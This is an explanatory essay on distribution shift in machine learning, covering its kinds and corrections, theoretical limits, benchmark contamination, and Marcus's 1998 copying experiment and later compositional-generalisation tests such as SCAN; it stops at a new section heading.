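# Distribution shift: why machine learning fails on unfamiliar inputs, and whether reasoning models have overcome it

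## What distribution shift is and why it causes errors

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning system is trained on and the data it is later used on. For example, a spam filter gets worse as spammers change their wording, and a diagnostic program that works well in one hospital makes more mistakes in another. Researchers have recorded such failures since the 1990s, under names such as dataset shift, domain shift and sample selection bias. In *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues wrote that the problem probably affects every analysis of real-world data in some form.

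The psychologist Gary Marcus argues that no AI system can be generally intelligent, meaning able to learn and do the range of things that people can, until someone solves distribution shift. People disagree about whether the newest AI models have solved it, partly because they disagree about what would count as a solution. The statistical theory of distribution shift is older than these models, but it still helps settle what would count.

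### Training, testing and expected error

Machine learning replaces hand-written rules with examples. In the standard case, each example pairs an input x, such as a chest X-ray, with the right answer y, called the label, such as "pneumonia" or "healthy". A training program adjusts the numbers inside a model until its answers mostly agree with the labels. Developers then measure the model's accuracy on a test set, which contains examples they kept out of training.

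Textbook theory assumes that both groups come from one source. More exactly, there is a probability distribution P(x, y), which gives every possible pair its chance of turning up, and every training and test example is an independent draw from it. What developers would like to know is the expected error, or risk, which is the average loss over everything the distribution could produce:

R(f) = Σ P(x, y) · ℓ(f(x), y), where the sum runs over all pairs (x, y)

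Here f(x) is the model's answer and ℓ is the loss, a number for how bad that answer is. If ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, R(f) is the chance of a wrong answer. We can't calculate R(f) directly because we don't know P. But we can estimate it with the average loss on the training examples, and for models of limited complexity, the estimate is guaranteed to come close to the true value given enough examples. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009) point out in *A theory of learning from different domains* that most machine learning research takes place in this single-source setting.

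Now suppose that there are two distributions, P_train and P_test. The error that users experience is

R_test(f) = Σ P_test(x, y) · ℓ(f(x), y)

while the average over the training examples still approaches R_train(f), the same sum with P_train in it. The guarantee that has gone is the one connecting the developers' measurement with the users' experience. Collecting more data of the old kind does not bring it back, since a larger sample only gives a sharper estimate of the wrong quantity. If we subtract one sum from the other, we also see where the damage comes from: pairs that are more common in use than in training, and on which the model does badly. The two tend to go together, because an error on a rare input costs very little during training. A shift towards inputs that the model handles well does no harm at all.

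A model can also score well in training for a reason that does not hold elsewhere. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, describes a startup that wanted to build a blood test for a disease of older men. It had samples from sick patients, but healthy older men were hard to recruit, so it asked university students for blood instead. A classifier could have told the two groups apart almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or diet, but it would have been of little use on real patients. Researchers call such features shortcuts.

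### Three kinds of shift

P(x, y) equals P(x) · P(y|x), the frequency of each input times the probability of each answer given that input. It also equals P(y) · P(x|y), the frequency of each answer times the probability of each input given that answer. The usual names for shifts depend on which of these factors changes.

In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y|x) stays the same. The textbook example is a cat-and-dog classifier trained on photographs and then given cartoons. The pictures look different, but the correct label for a picture of a cat is still "cat".

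In concept shift, P(y|x) itself changes, so the same input has a different correct answer. Americans in different regions use different names for soft drinks, so a translation system that is correct in one state may be wrong in another.

In label shift, P(y) changes and P(x|y) stays the same. This is the natural assumption in medicine, where diseases cause symptoms. During an epidemic, more people have the disease, but it causes the same symptoms as before. Label shift can make a good test's positive results much less reliable. Suppose a test is positive for 90% of ill patients (its sensitivity) and negative for 90% of healthy ones (its specificity). Its developers try it on 1,000 patients, half of whom are ill. It is positive for 450 of the 500 ill patients and 50 of the 500 healthy ones, so 90% of its positive results are right. A clinic then uses it on 1,000 patients, of whom 5% are ill.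 It is positive for 45 of the 50 ill patients and 95 of the 950 healthy ones, so only 45 of its 140 positive results, or about 32%, are right.

Nothing about the test has changed. It even gives the right result for 90% of all patients in both settings, so a developer who watches only overall accuracy would miss the problem. (In the clinic, a rule that declares everybody healthy would score 95%.)

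Label shift, at least, can be corrected. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) showed how to recover the new disease rate from the predictor's outputs, without any confirmed diagnoses from the new setting. In the example above, if a share q of the clinic's patients is ill, the test will be positive for 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) of them. If 14% of the clinic's tests are positive, then q = 5%, and doctors can discount positive results accordingly. The method works only if the training data contain every class, the predictor can tell the classes apart, and ill patients still look as they did before. If a new strain caused different symptoms, the calculation would give a wrong rate without any warning.

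### Reweighting the training data, and where it stops working

For covariate shift the classic correction is importance weighting, which the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira proposed in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). Each training example gets a weight equal to the ratio

w(x) = P_test(x) / P_train(x)

Suppose that 90% of the training images are photographs and 10% are cartoons, but users will send equal numbers of each. A photograph then gets the weight 0.5/0.9, about 0.56, and a cartoon gets 0.5/0.1, which is 5. An error on a cartoon now costs nine times as much as an error on a photograph. The justification takes one line. Multiply each term of the training sum by w(x), and P_train cancels:

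Σ P_train(x, y) · w(x) · ℓ(f(x), y) = Σ P_test(x, y) · ℓ(f(x), y) = R_test(f)

Developers can estimate the weights without labels from the new setting by training a second classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs. The more confidently the classifier assigns an input to the test group, the higher that input's weight.

In the opening chapter of the book edited by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, Amos Storkey argues that covariate shift does not always need correcting. His example is a public smoking ban, which changes how much people smoke but not the risk of lung cancer for a person with given habits, so a model that has this relation right needs no adjustment. He says weighting helps when the model is too simple to be right everywhere. For example, weights can make a straight line fit a curve well over the range that matters, though it will fit badly elsewhere. With limited data,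 weighting also makes the estimates vary more from sample to sample.

Both sides of this argument assume that the training data contain some examples of the relevant kind. The set of inputs with a non-zero chance of appearing in training is called the support of the training distribution. If cartoons are outside the support, their weight is 0.5 divided by zero, and the training set contains no cartoons to apply it to. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023) proved in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* that the weighted training error is then lower than the true expected error for every possible model, as long as the loss is always above zero, as it is for commonly used loss functions. This happens because inputs outside the support add to the true error but not to the weighted training error.

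Fang and colleagues illustrated this with points in a two-by-two grid of squares. The training data came from the two left squares and the test data from all four. With one arrangement of the labels, importance weighting still worked, presumably because the boundary learned on the left happened to continue correctly on the right. With another arrangement, it failed completely. Their own method did well with both, but it used one labelled example from each square, including the two missing from the training data.

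### What theory can promise

How badly can a model do in a new setting? The best-known answer is an inequality that Ben-David and colleagues proved in 2009 for classifiers with two possible answers. They call the setting of the training data the source S and the new setting the target T. With high probability, every classifier h in a given family satisfies

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + 4√[(2d log(2m′) + log(2/δ)) / m′] + λ

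The left side is the error rate in the new setting. On the right side:

- ε_S(h) is the error rate in the old setting, which ordinary training reduces.
- d(S, T) is the divergence between the two sets of inputs. Take any two classifiers from the family, and compare how often they disagree with each other on source inputs and on target inputs. The divergence is twice the largest such gap. Differences between the settings that could never matter to a classifier of this family drop out, and estimating the divergence requires no labels.
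- The square-root term allows for estimating the divergence from only m′ inputs per setting. The plain d in it measures how flexible the family is (its VC dimension), and δ is the chance that the whole bound fails. The term shrinks as m′ grows.
- λ is the error of the best single classifier for both settings, with its source error and target error added together.

When a spam filter moves from one group of users to a new user, the last term, λ, is small if they all agree on what spam is. If they disagree, no filter in the family suits both the old users and the new one, and training on the old users cannot produce a good filter for the new user. But checking whether λ is small requires labeling messages from the new user, which everyone hoped to avoid. The bound is also only an upper limit, so a large value does not mean that the model will fail. For a big neural network, d is so large that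 the formula seldom gives a useful number. The formula is mostly useful as a list of what can go wrong.

Even a cleverer learner cannot do without any of these conditions. The simplest demonstration is a thought experiment in Dive into Deep Learning, in which the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped overnight while the pictures stay the same. A learner that has only the pictures cannot tell whether the swap happened, so any answer it gives will be wrong in one of the two cases.

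Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, turned this kind of reasoning into proofs for much milder shifts. They space points evenly and closely along a line. The odd-numbered points, all labeled 0, are the training data, and the even-numbered points between them are the test data. No point changes its label, so this is covariate shift, and a classifier that cuts the line in two can barely distinguish the two sets of inputs. Yet the even-numbered points could all be labeled 0 or all be labeled 1. The learner receives the same data in both cases, so its error rates in the two cases add up to 1, and it must be wrong at least half the time in one of them. This holds for every learner that has no labels for the test points, however much data or computing power it has.

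Importance weighting does no better in this setting. In the same paper, two tasks have identical training data, but reweighting cuts the error from 100% to almost nothing in one and does the reverse in the other. One modest positive result remains, which is that even the simplest learner succeeds if the training and test inputs are similar and some single classifier works well on both.

Theorists call results of this type "no free lunch" theorems. They imply that nobody will ever build a learner that copes with every possible shift, so Marcus's demand only makes sense as a demand to handle the shifts that matter. The obvious standard is what people can handle, since adaptation clearly works in humans and animals, as Ben-David and colleagues remark. A child who knows cats from photographs will recognise a cartoon cat, but would misname both animals if the words "cat" and "dog" swapped meanings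 and nobody mentioned it. This standard is rough, because people differ and machines cope with some shifts that defeat people, but experiments can test whether a machine meets it.

### Interpolation and extrapolation

People often say that neural networks interpolate but do not extrapolate, meaning that they answer well between known examples and badly beyond them. This description depends on how "between" is defined, and the standard definition leads to an odd result.

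Under the standard definition, a model interpolates when a new point lies inside the convex hull of its training data and extrapolates when the point lies outside it. For points on a sheet of paper, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them all. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) applies this definition to the data that neural networks work with, such as images, where each pixel is a dimension. It starts from a theorem about N points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the chance that a new point falls inside their hull goes to zero unless N exceeds roughly 2^(d/2)/d. For 100 dimensions, that is already about 11 trillion points, and even a tiny image has several hundred dimensions.

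Real images behave in the same way. Balestriero and colleagues measured what share of test images lay inside the hull of the training images in three standard collections (MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet). As they included more pixels, the share fell towards zero well before they had used them all. It also fell when they replaced the pixels with a trained network's 512-dimensional internal representation. With 10 of these dimensions, chosen at random, at least 90% of test images were inside the hull, but with 30 the share was 14% for MNIST, 1% for ImageNet and 0% for CIFAR. They concluded that working models extrapolate practically all the time, that many do so very well, and that whether a model is interpolating or extrapolating therefore tells us little about how it will perform.

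Laurent Bonnasse-Gahot disputed part of this. In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (2022), he used a second network to compress the activity of a trained network's last hidden layer, and found that the activity varies along only a few dimensions. In that compressed space, most test examples do lie inside the hull. The two findings are compatible because a curve winding through many dimensions still has a high-dimensional hull, as Balestriero and colleagues had shown, and Bonnasse-Gahot's compression in effect straightened the curve. Whether a network interpolates thus depends on the choice of coordinates. He still supports their main point, having also found that lying inside the hull does not seem to be the relevant criterion.

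The test images in these experiments came from the same collections as the training images, so the results don't show that neural networks have overcome distribution shift. Nearly all of the test images lay outside the hull, but they were still in-distribution, meaning from the same source as the training data. This is possible because the hull depends on the particular examples collected, while the support depends on what the source could have produced. The 2021 argument refutes a slogan about interpolation, but it does not solve the problem of inputs from another source.

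The term "extrapolation" is still useful if we say which quantity exceeds its range in the training data. That quantity could be the size of a number or the length of a sentence. Samiei, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Reasoning to Learning*, add the complexity of the solution. Reading the Roman numeral XX takes one or two steps and reading LXXXIX takes many more, though the symbols are all familiar. The researchers argue that more training data alone cannot remove this kind of shift, because there can always be a problem whose solution is longer than any in the data. That is true, but only experiments can show how far beyond its training range a given model will succeed.

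### When the training data are unknown

Every definition so far compares two distributions, so applying one requires inspecting both. Researchers could do this for older image classifiers, which they trained on ImageNet, a public collection of mainly natural photographs, and tested on sketches and paintings. Those test images were clearly out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning from a different source. Many of today's models learn from a large part of the web, which also contains sketches and paintings, and most of the companies that build them do not publish their training data, so outsiders often cannot tell whether a test image is OOD.

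Experiments that control the data show how much difference this makes. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) reports that CLIP, a widely used image model, became significantly less accurate on artistic renditions when it was trained only on the natural images from a public web collection. The paper describes an "illusion of OOD [out-of-distribution] generalization". In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) tested models on six new image distortions that web images were unlikely to contain. These were hard for current models, but the best models matched or beat the best human observers. Familiarity therefore explains part of the improvement in image models, but not all of it, at least on these distortions.

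With text, the usual worry is contamination, which means that test items or close relatives of them appear in the training data. Developers filter out exact copies, but paraphrases are much harder to catch. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) could measure the problem because the training data of the language model they studied, Olmo 3, are public. They looked for "semantic duplicates", training items that pose the same task as a test item in different words or supply the idea needed to solve it. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of the problems they took from the competition site CodeForces. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

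They then trained the model further on duplicates of half of a test's items. On MuSR, a set of reasoning problems, accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves, including the one whose items had no duplicates. When duplicates made up only 4 in 10,000 training items, the rate the team estimated for real training data, accuracy on the half without duplicates still rose by 10 to 11 points. Scores on related tests mostly did not improve, but that finding is weaker than it sounds because Olmo 3 scored near chance on the test related to MuSR. What counts as an unfair advantage is also debatable, since one MBPP exercise is to flatten a nested list, a task most working programmers have also seen before.

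When a model's training data is secret, outsiders have to infer contamination from its behaviour. In *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025) put a few other items from the same test before each test question. This usually raises a model's confidence if the test is new to it, and may lower it if the test was in its training data. They found strong evidence of memorisation in several models whose makers do not disclose their data. But detectors can miss contamination. In the experiments of *No Memorization, No Detection* (2026), one published detector did no better than chance on small models that the experimenters had contaminated on purpose, although simpler methods did detect the contamination.

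Another approach is to infer that data are OOD from a drop in the model's performance. *OODBench* (2026) does this for closed models, using the drops of open models as a reference. This reasoning is close to circular, because if failure is the sign that an input was unfamiliar, a model that handled unfamiliar inputs perfectly would appear never to have received any. It is better to use tests written after the model's training ended. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, reports that the language model GPT-4 did much worse on medium and hard competition problems from after its cut-off date. However, a new problem may still be of a very old type, so its date doesn't show whether it is unfamiliar to the model.

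### How developers train language models and reasoning models

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible next token. A token is a word or part of a word. In pretraining, developers run the network over a very large body of text, usually much of the public internet, and adjust it to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. To produce an answer, software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The definitions above apply to LLMs, with x as the text so far and y as the next token.

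Post-training then turns this text predictor into an assistant. The developers of Olmo 3, for instance, used example questions with good answers, then pairs of answers of which one was better, and finally reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and receives a reward for success. (It was in this last set of data that Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of about half of a published logic test. The Olmo team has since corrected the error.)

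A reasoning model is an LLM that has been given much more reinforcement learning of a particular kind. Developers collect problems from verifiable domains, where a program can check the answers, such as mathematics problems with known results or programming tasks with automatic tests. For each problem, the model writes many attempts, each with a long intermediate text, called the chain of thought, followed by an answer. The program checks the answers, and the training algorithm makes the text of successful attempts more probable and that of failed ones less so. Over many rounds, the chains tend to grow longer and begin to include checks of earlier steps and fresh starts after mistakes. Developers can also allow longer chains when people use the model, which uses more test-time compute, the computation done to answer a question. *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (Zhang, Dong and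 colleagues, 2026) showed in theory that a chain of thought can break an unfamiliar question into familiar ones, though errors may build up along the way.

A language model usually runs inside a harness, ordinary software that feeds it inputs, stores its notes and runs tools such as a calculator or a code interpreter. The harness adds more ways for conditions to shift. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, counts changes in prompt style, tools and the scoring rule as shifts for a language model, alongside changes in subject matter. A model that can answer a question correctly may still lose the mark because the test requires an unusual format.

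Reinforcement learning also makes the training distribution harder to define. Part of the training text is now the model's own attempts at problems, so outsiders would have no fixed collection to search for duplicates even if the company shared its data. And most of the rewards come from domains where answers can be verified, so a question about a legal dispute or a business plan may resemble thousands of pages of pretraining text but still be far from anything the model saw during reinforcement learning.

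## The 1998 network that copied even numbers but not odd ones

In the 1980s and 1990s, psychologists argued about how children learn the past tense of English verbs. Most verbs add -ed (walk, walked), but many common ones are irregular (go, went). The traditional explanation was that children memorise the irregular verbs and apply a rule to the rest. In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland built a small neural network that learned past tenses from examples and contained no explicit rule, and they suggested that children might learn in a similar way. Steven Pinker and Alan Prince objected in 1988 that such networks lack variables, meaning that nothing in them stands for "any verb stem", whatever the verb sounds like.

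People easily understand Pinker's example sentence, in which Yeltsin "outgorbacheved" Gorbachev, although the verb resembles no other. But when Prasada and Pinker tried the 1986 network on invented verbs, it tended to produce odd past tenses, such as "bro" for "ploanth" and "freezled" for "frilg". In *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*, Marcus recalls that he and Pinker argued for a hybrid, with a network for the irregular verbs and a rule for the regular ones.

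Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, then tested networks on a much simpler rule, which was to copy the input.

### The experiment

The task was to copy a ten-digit binary number from input to output, which is the identity function, f(x) = x. Marcus's network had ten input units, one for each digit, followed by ten hidden units and ten output units. In binary, even numbers end in 0 and odd numbers end in 1.

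When Marcus trained the network on all 1,024 possible numbers, it learned to copy every one. He then trained it only on even numbers. In an interview with Hoffmann, *Not on the Best Path*, he recalled that networks trained this way could copy some even numbers that were new to them. They failed systematically on odd numbers. Given ten ones, the network returned nine ones and a zero. Changing the learning rate, the number of hidden units, the number of hidden layers or the order of the examples did not help. When Marcus informally gave people a five-digit version, they consistently copied the final 1.

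Training on even numbers and testing on odd ones is the most severe kind of covariate shift. The rule stays the same, but odd numbers have no chance of appearing in training, so reweighting the training examples cannot make up for their absence.

### Why the last digit stays at zero

Marcus uses a four-digit version of the problem in *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of his book *The Algebraic Mind*. After training on numbers that end in 0, such as 1010, his network generally output 1110 when given 1111. We can work out why by hand if we leave out the hidden layer, which doesn't affect the result.

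Each output unit then multiplies the four input digits by four weights of its own, adds the results and a constant, and converts the sum into an activation between 0 and 1. A sum of zero gives an activation of 0.5, and anything above 0.5 counts as a 1. After each example, the standard training algorithm, backpropagation, changes every weight by

change in weight = learning rate × error signal × input digit

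error signal = (target − activation) × activation × (1 − activation)

The constant changes in the same way, with a 1 in place of the input digit. Suppose all weights and constants start at zero, the learning rate is 1, and the first training example is 1010. Every output unit then has an activation of 0.5.

- The unit for the first digit has the target 1, so its error signal is (1 − 0.5) × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. Its weights from the first and third inputs rise by 0.125.
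- The unit for the last digit has the target 0, so its error signal is −0.125. Its weights from the first and third inputs fall by 0.125, and so does its constant. Its weight from the last input changes by −0.125 × 0, which is nothing.

Over the other even numbers, the first unit develops a large positive weight from the first input and small weights from the others. This happens because the first input digit always matches the unit's target, while the other digits often don't. The last unit's target is 0 in every example, so its error signal is always negative, and its constant and its weights from the first three inputs only go down. Its activation is soon close to 0 for every even number.

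Now give the network 1111. The first three inputs push the last unit's sum further below zero. The last input adds its own weight, which is still exactly where it started. The answer is 1110. (In practice the weights start at small random values, so the last input adds a small random amount, which is seldom enough to change the answer.)

The last unit needed a large weight from the input in its own position, like those the other three units had acquired. But the formula for its weights contains its own target and activation, not those of the other units, so their success had no effect on it. Marcus calls this "output independence." He calls the other half of the problem, that a weight never changes while its input is 0, "input independence," and the two together "training independence."

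A hidden layer does not remove the problem. All the output units share the same hidden units, so they influence one another to some extent. But each output unit still has its own weights from the hidden layer, and training adjusts the last unit's weights using only examples where its correct output is 0.

More practice with the last digit does not necessarily help either. Marcus first trained his ten-digit network to copy all numbers, including odd ones, and then trained it to reverse the order of the digits, using only even numbers. Despite its earlier practice with a final 1, the network did not learn to reverse odd numbers. But people who are shown that W X H becomes H X W will turn S O C into C O S, and will even reverse a row of unfamiliar squiggles.

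### Marcus's explanation: training space and variables

Marcus defined the training space by the values that each feature takes in training. In the four-digit problem, each digit is a feature. If the training examples are 1010, 0100, 1110 and 0000, the number 0110 is new but inside the training space, because each of its digits appears in the same position in at least one example. The number 1111 is outside, because no example ends in 1. He proposed that networks of this type can sometimes generalise one-to-one rules such as copying to new inputs inside the training space, but cannot generalise them to inputs outside it.

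He informally described this as interpolation versus extrapolation, but his boundary differs from the convex hull. Binary numbers are the corners of a cube (in four or ten dimensions), and no corner lies between the others, so by the hull definition every new number would require extrapolation, including the even numbers that his networks copied correctly. His definition predicts the successes and failures in this experiment much better.

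The training space also depends on how the designer encodes the inputs. In a second experiment, Marcus gave each word its own input unit and trained a network to continue sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip". The network did not predict "blicket" when given "a blicket is a". He argued that training on 999 such words would not help the network complete the sentence for the thousandth.

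Marcus proposed an operation over variables instead. A computer copies a number by applying the same instruction to every digit, so it doesn't matter whether a 1 has ever occurred in the last position. The rule "the output equals x" applies to any x, just as "add -ed" applies to any regular verb. Marcus argued that a network must have some machinery for variables built in to generalise as people do, and he expected that backpropagation alone would never produce it. He did not conclude that neural networks are useless or that brains aren't made of them. His later view that AI cannot become generally intelligent without solving distribution shift grew out of the 1998 result.

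### Was the network wrong?

The training data are equally consistent with two functions. One copies every number, and the other copies even numbers but subtracts 1 from odd ones. The final digit was 0 in every answer the network was trained to give. Marcus acknowledges this and calls the network's answer a reasonable induction, but he objects that it differs from the human one. The impossibility theorems described earlier show that, in general, a learner can be right about unfamiliar inputs only if its built-in biases happen to suit them. The experiment is therefore evidence about the biases of a certain type of network, and the dispute that followed was about how much has to change to give a network better ones.

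In *Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure* (1998), Elman replied that the failure was unimportant and compared it to a failure of perception. Cats raised without seeing horizontal stripes do not develop the neurons that respond to them, and people do not see infrared light. A unit that is always off during training is like a sense the network has never used, while people enter an experiment with years of experience. This is a fair point about the copying experiment, but it does not explain the reversal experiment, in which the network had already used the last digit.

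Elman thought a more interesting question was whether a network can use a familiar word in a new role. He trained one to predict the next word in simple sentences in which "boy" was never the object of a verb. After 10,000 training steps, the network predicted "boy" as a possible ending for "the girl talks to", because "boy" had otherwise appeared in much the same contexts as "girl" and other words for people. Marcus answered that this was not the kind of generalisation he had ruled out. Many words can follow "talks to", whereas only one can complete "a blicket is a".

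### Changing the network

Another way to answer Marcus is to build a network that passes his test, most easily by changing the encoding. If a single input unit holds the whole number as its activation, and a single output unit does the same, then one weight of 1.0 copies every number, and the network can learn that weight from a few examples. Marcus discussed this network himself. He said that its input unit is a variable, and that the network cannot learn arbitrary pairings, such as names with telephone numbers.

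Mitchell and Bowers (2021), in *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, kept the separate digits but changed the weights. They used a convolutional layer, which applies one set of weights at every position. In the four-digit example, what the network learns from the first three positions then also applies to the fourth. Convolutional networks, which are standard in image recognition, were almost two decades old when Marcus published his paper. Mitchell and Bowers trained an ordinary network and a convolutional one on the 16 even five-digit numbers and tested them on the 16 odd ones. Averaged over 100 runs, the ordinary network got 12% of the odd numbers right and the convolutional one got 100%.

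Marcus had also anticipated a similar network, in which one copying unit moves along the digits, but dismissed it as a version of the program "repeat for each digit: copy it". Counting every successful network as a disguised symbol system makes his position hard to refute. But Mitchell and Bowers's result does fit his claim that some structure has to be built in. They shared weights across positions because they knew that all positions follow the same rule, and they describe algebraic rules and shared weights as two ways to meet the same requirement.

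Marcus extended the argument to infants in 1999, when he and colleagues played seven-month-olds two minutes of syllables in a pattern such as ABA ("ga ti ga", "li na li"), then entirely new syllables. The infants looked longer towards the source of the sound when the new syllables broke the pattern ("wo fe fe") than when they kept to it ("wo fe wo"). Marcus took this as evidence that infants learn abstract rules, and reported that an ordinary network could not do the same. Other researchers soon published networks that learned at least parts of the task. Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020) recount in *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks* that the two sides could not agree on what a network would have to do to count as having learned the rule.

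Geiger and colleagues accept Marcus's result and give a mathematical argument for it, but they say it applies only to certain encodings. Marcus's networks had a separate unit for each word or feature, so a new word activated weights that training had never changed. Geiger and colleagues represented each item by a list of random numbers, so every unit was active for every item and training adjusted all the weights. An ordinary network with one hidden layer learned to detect whether two items were the same, and was nearly perfect on items absent from training. Another network learned to continue the ABA pattern with new items, after they also changed its output. A standard language model chooses from a fixed list of words and never learns to choose one that was missing from training, so they had the network produce a list of numbers and chose the item whose list was closest.

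This is stronger evidence against Marcus than the convolutional network, because the researchers did not build the rule or its symmetry into the weights. But the networks needed over 1,000 examples to learn "same" and tens of thousands to learn the ABA pattern, while the infants listened for two minutes. The new items also came from the same random source as the old ones. With one unit per word, a new word lies outside the support of the training data, but with random numbers it is another draw from a familiar distribution. The encoding removed the shift, so the networks did not have to cope with it. That is still a solution wherever designers can find such an encoding, and modern language models do represent words as lists of numbers, which they learn during training.

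### SCAN: new combinations of familiar words

People do much more with rules than copy digits; for example, they combine them. Anyone who knows what "twice" means and learns a new verb, "to dax", immediately understands "dax twice". Researchers call this compositional generalisation, the ability to combine familiar parts correctly in ways that never occurred in training.

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, designed a test of it called SCAN. It contains 20,910 commands, built from 13 words, and the correct sequence of actions for each. For example, "jump thrice" becomes JUMP JUMP JUMP, and "jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP. They trained recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time and were then the leading method for machine translation. They tried 180 variants, and divided the commands between training and testing in several ways:

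| Training commands | Test commands | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A random 80% | The other 20% | 99.8% |
| Those needing up to 22 actions | Those needing 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" only by itself, other actions in all combinations | "Turn left" in combinations | 90.3% |
| "Jump" only by itself, other actions in all combinations | "Jump" in combinations | 1.2% |

The networks did more than memorise on the random split, where one trained on only 4% of the commands got about 93% of the rest right. But they got almost none of the new "jump" commands right. The difference between "jump" and "turn left" lies in the outputs. During training, the action LTURN also occurred in the answers to commands such as "walk left", so the networks had many examples of how it combines with other actions, while JUMP occurred only in the answer to "jump". Similarly, in Marcus's experiment, the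 network's experience with the other digits did not carry over to the last one.

The networks improved gradually when their training included some combinations with "jump". Their accuracy on the remaining combinations was 38.3% after 8 different examples, 77.8% after 16 and 88.4% after 32. The networks also had strange gaps in what they learned. For example, one network correctly carried out "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left", a mistake nobody who understood the first command would make.

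The low score on long sequences is harder to interpret. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) points out that commands such as "walk around left thrice" need 24 actions alone, so none were in the training set, yet about 80% of the test commands contain a phrase of this form. The split therefore tests a combination absent from training as well as length. Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018), in *Jump to better conclusions*, also found that SCAN did not always measure what its designers intended. They reversed the task, so that networks had to recover the command from the actions. Networks that did well on SCAN did not necessarily do well on this version.

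### How later systems passed SCAN

Several teams built specialised systems that combined networks with explicit rules and scored close to 100%, usually after training on the whole training set. In 2022, a general language model did equally well without any training on SCAN. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) gave a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 two sets of worked examples in its prompt. Eight examples showed how to break a long command into shorter ones, such as "look around right thrice and walk" into "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk". Fourteen more showed how to translate short commands into actions. The model translated the short commands in order, with its earlier answers added to the prompt each time, and then combined the translations.

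The model got 99.7% right on the split by length. With the same fourteen translations but without breaking down the commands, it got 16.2%. A script did a little of the work by expanding what the model wrote, such as "LOOK" * 2, into two actions.

SCAN had been public for years, and the researchers could not control what GPT-3 had learned from the internet. It is unlikely to have memorised the answers, though, because it did so badly on the same commands with the other prompt. A more important difference is that GPT-3's training text certainly contained "jump" in countless combinations, so the model never had to handle a word it knew only by itself. People also supplied the method for solving the task. Zhou and colleagues chose their fourteen translations to cover the meaning of every SCAN command, and *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) explains that eight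 examples of breaking commands down were enough because SCAN's grammar has only 20 rules. The result shows that a language model can apply rules to commands far longer than its examples when someone lays the rules out, but not that it would have found those rules in SCAN's training data.

The model also did not apply rules as reliably as a computer does. In one of its 13 errors on the test, it repeated an action nine times instead of twelve (four times three). Zhou and colleagues also asked it to join the last letters of a list of words, again after showing it how to build the answer step by step. It was right for 94% of four-word lists but only 74% of twelve-word lists. Its errors came mostly from dropping or adding a letter while copying.

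Lake and Baroni (2023) addressed the problem of the isolated word in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*. They took a standard transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and trained it on a long series of small tasks, each with its own randomly generated rules, instead of the usual single task with fixed word meanings. In each task, the network received a few examples (including, say, "skip" by itself) and then had to carry out a new combination ("skip twice"). Memorising a word's meaning was useless because it would be different in the next task, so the network had to take the meaning from the examples and combine it with the rest of the instruction. The weights stayed fixed during the final tests.

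Lake and Baroni gave 25 people and the network the same test, with 14 example instructions in an invented language and 10 new ones to carry out. People gave the answer the rules required 80.7% of the time, and the network did 82.4% of the time. When the experimenters always took the network's most probable answer, its best version got everything right. People's errors matter because the earlier papers mostly assumed that humans would find such tests trivial. The same training method also brought the error rate below 1% on SCAN's "jump" split and on the new-word problems of COGS, a similar test in which networks translate English sentences into logical formulas.

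These results refute the claim that a standard network cannot learn to combine new words systematically. But the researchers knew the test would involve new words, and the method worked by having the network practise with new words thousands of times. It did not carry over to other kinds of novelty, with an error rate of 100% on SCAN's split by length and on the three types of COGS problem that involve new sentence structures. Lake and Baroni also say they are modelling the skills of adults, not how people acquire them.

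### Compositional tests in 2025 and 2026

*Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) notes that many methods now score nearly perfectly on SCAN and COGS, but that they need either extra training data or major changes to the network that nobody has shown to work beyond such tests. Ordinary training still leaves a large gap between performance on familiar and new combinations. *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026) cites the original COGS results, in which transformers scored 96–99% on sentences like those in training and 16–35% on new kinds of combination.

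Researchers still use these tests to compare training methods. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026), for example, uses SCAN, COGS and two tests of turning questions into database queries to compare reinforcement learning with training on correct answers. Others have moved to harder material or to small language models whose training data they control completely. *ClassicLogic* (2026) uses classic puzzle games, arguing that the older tests mostly measure an implicit grasp of composition, while games also require making a long plan and carrying it out.

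## Marcus's argument that general intelligence requires solving it

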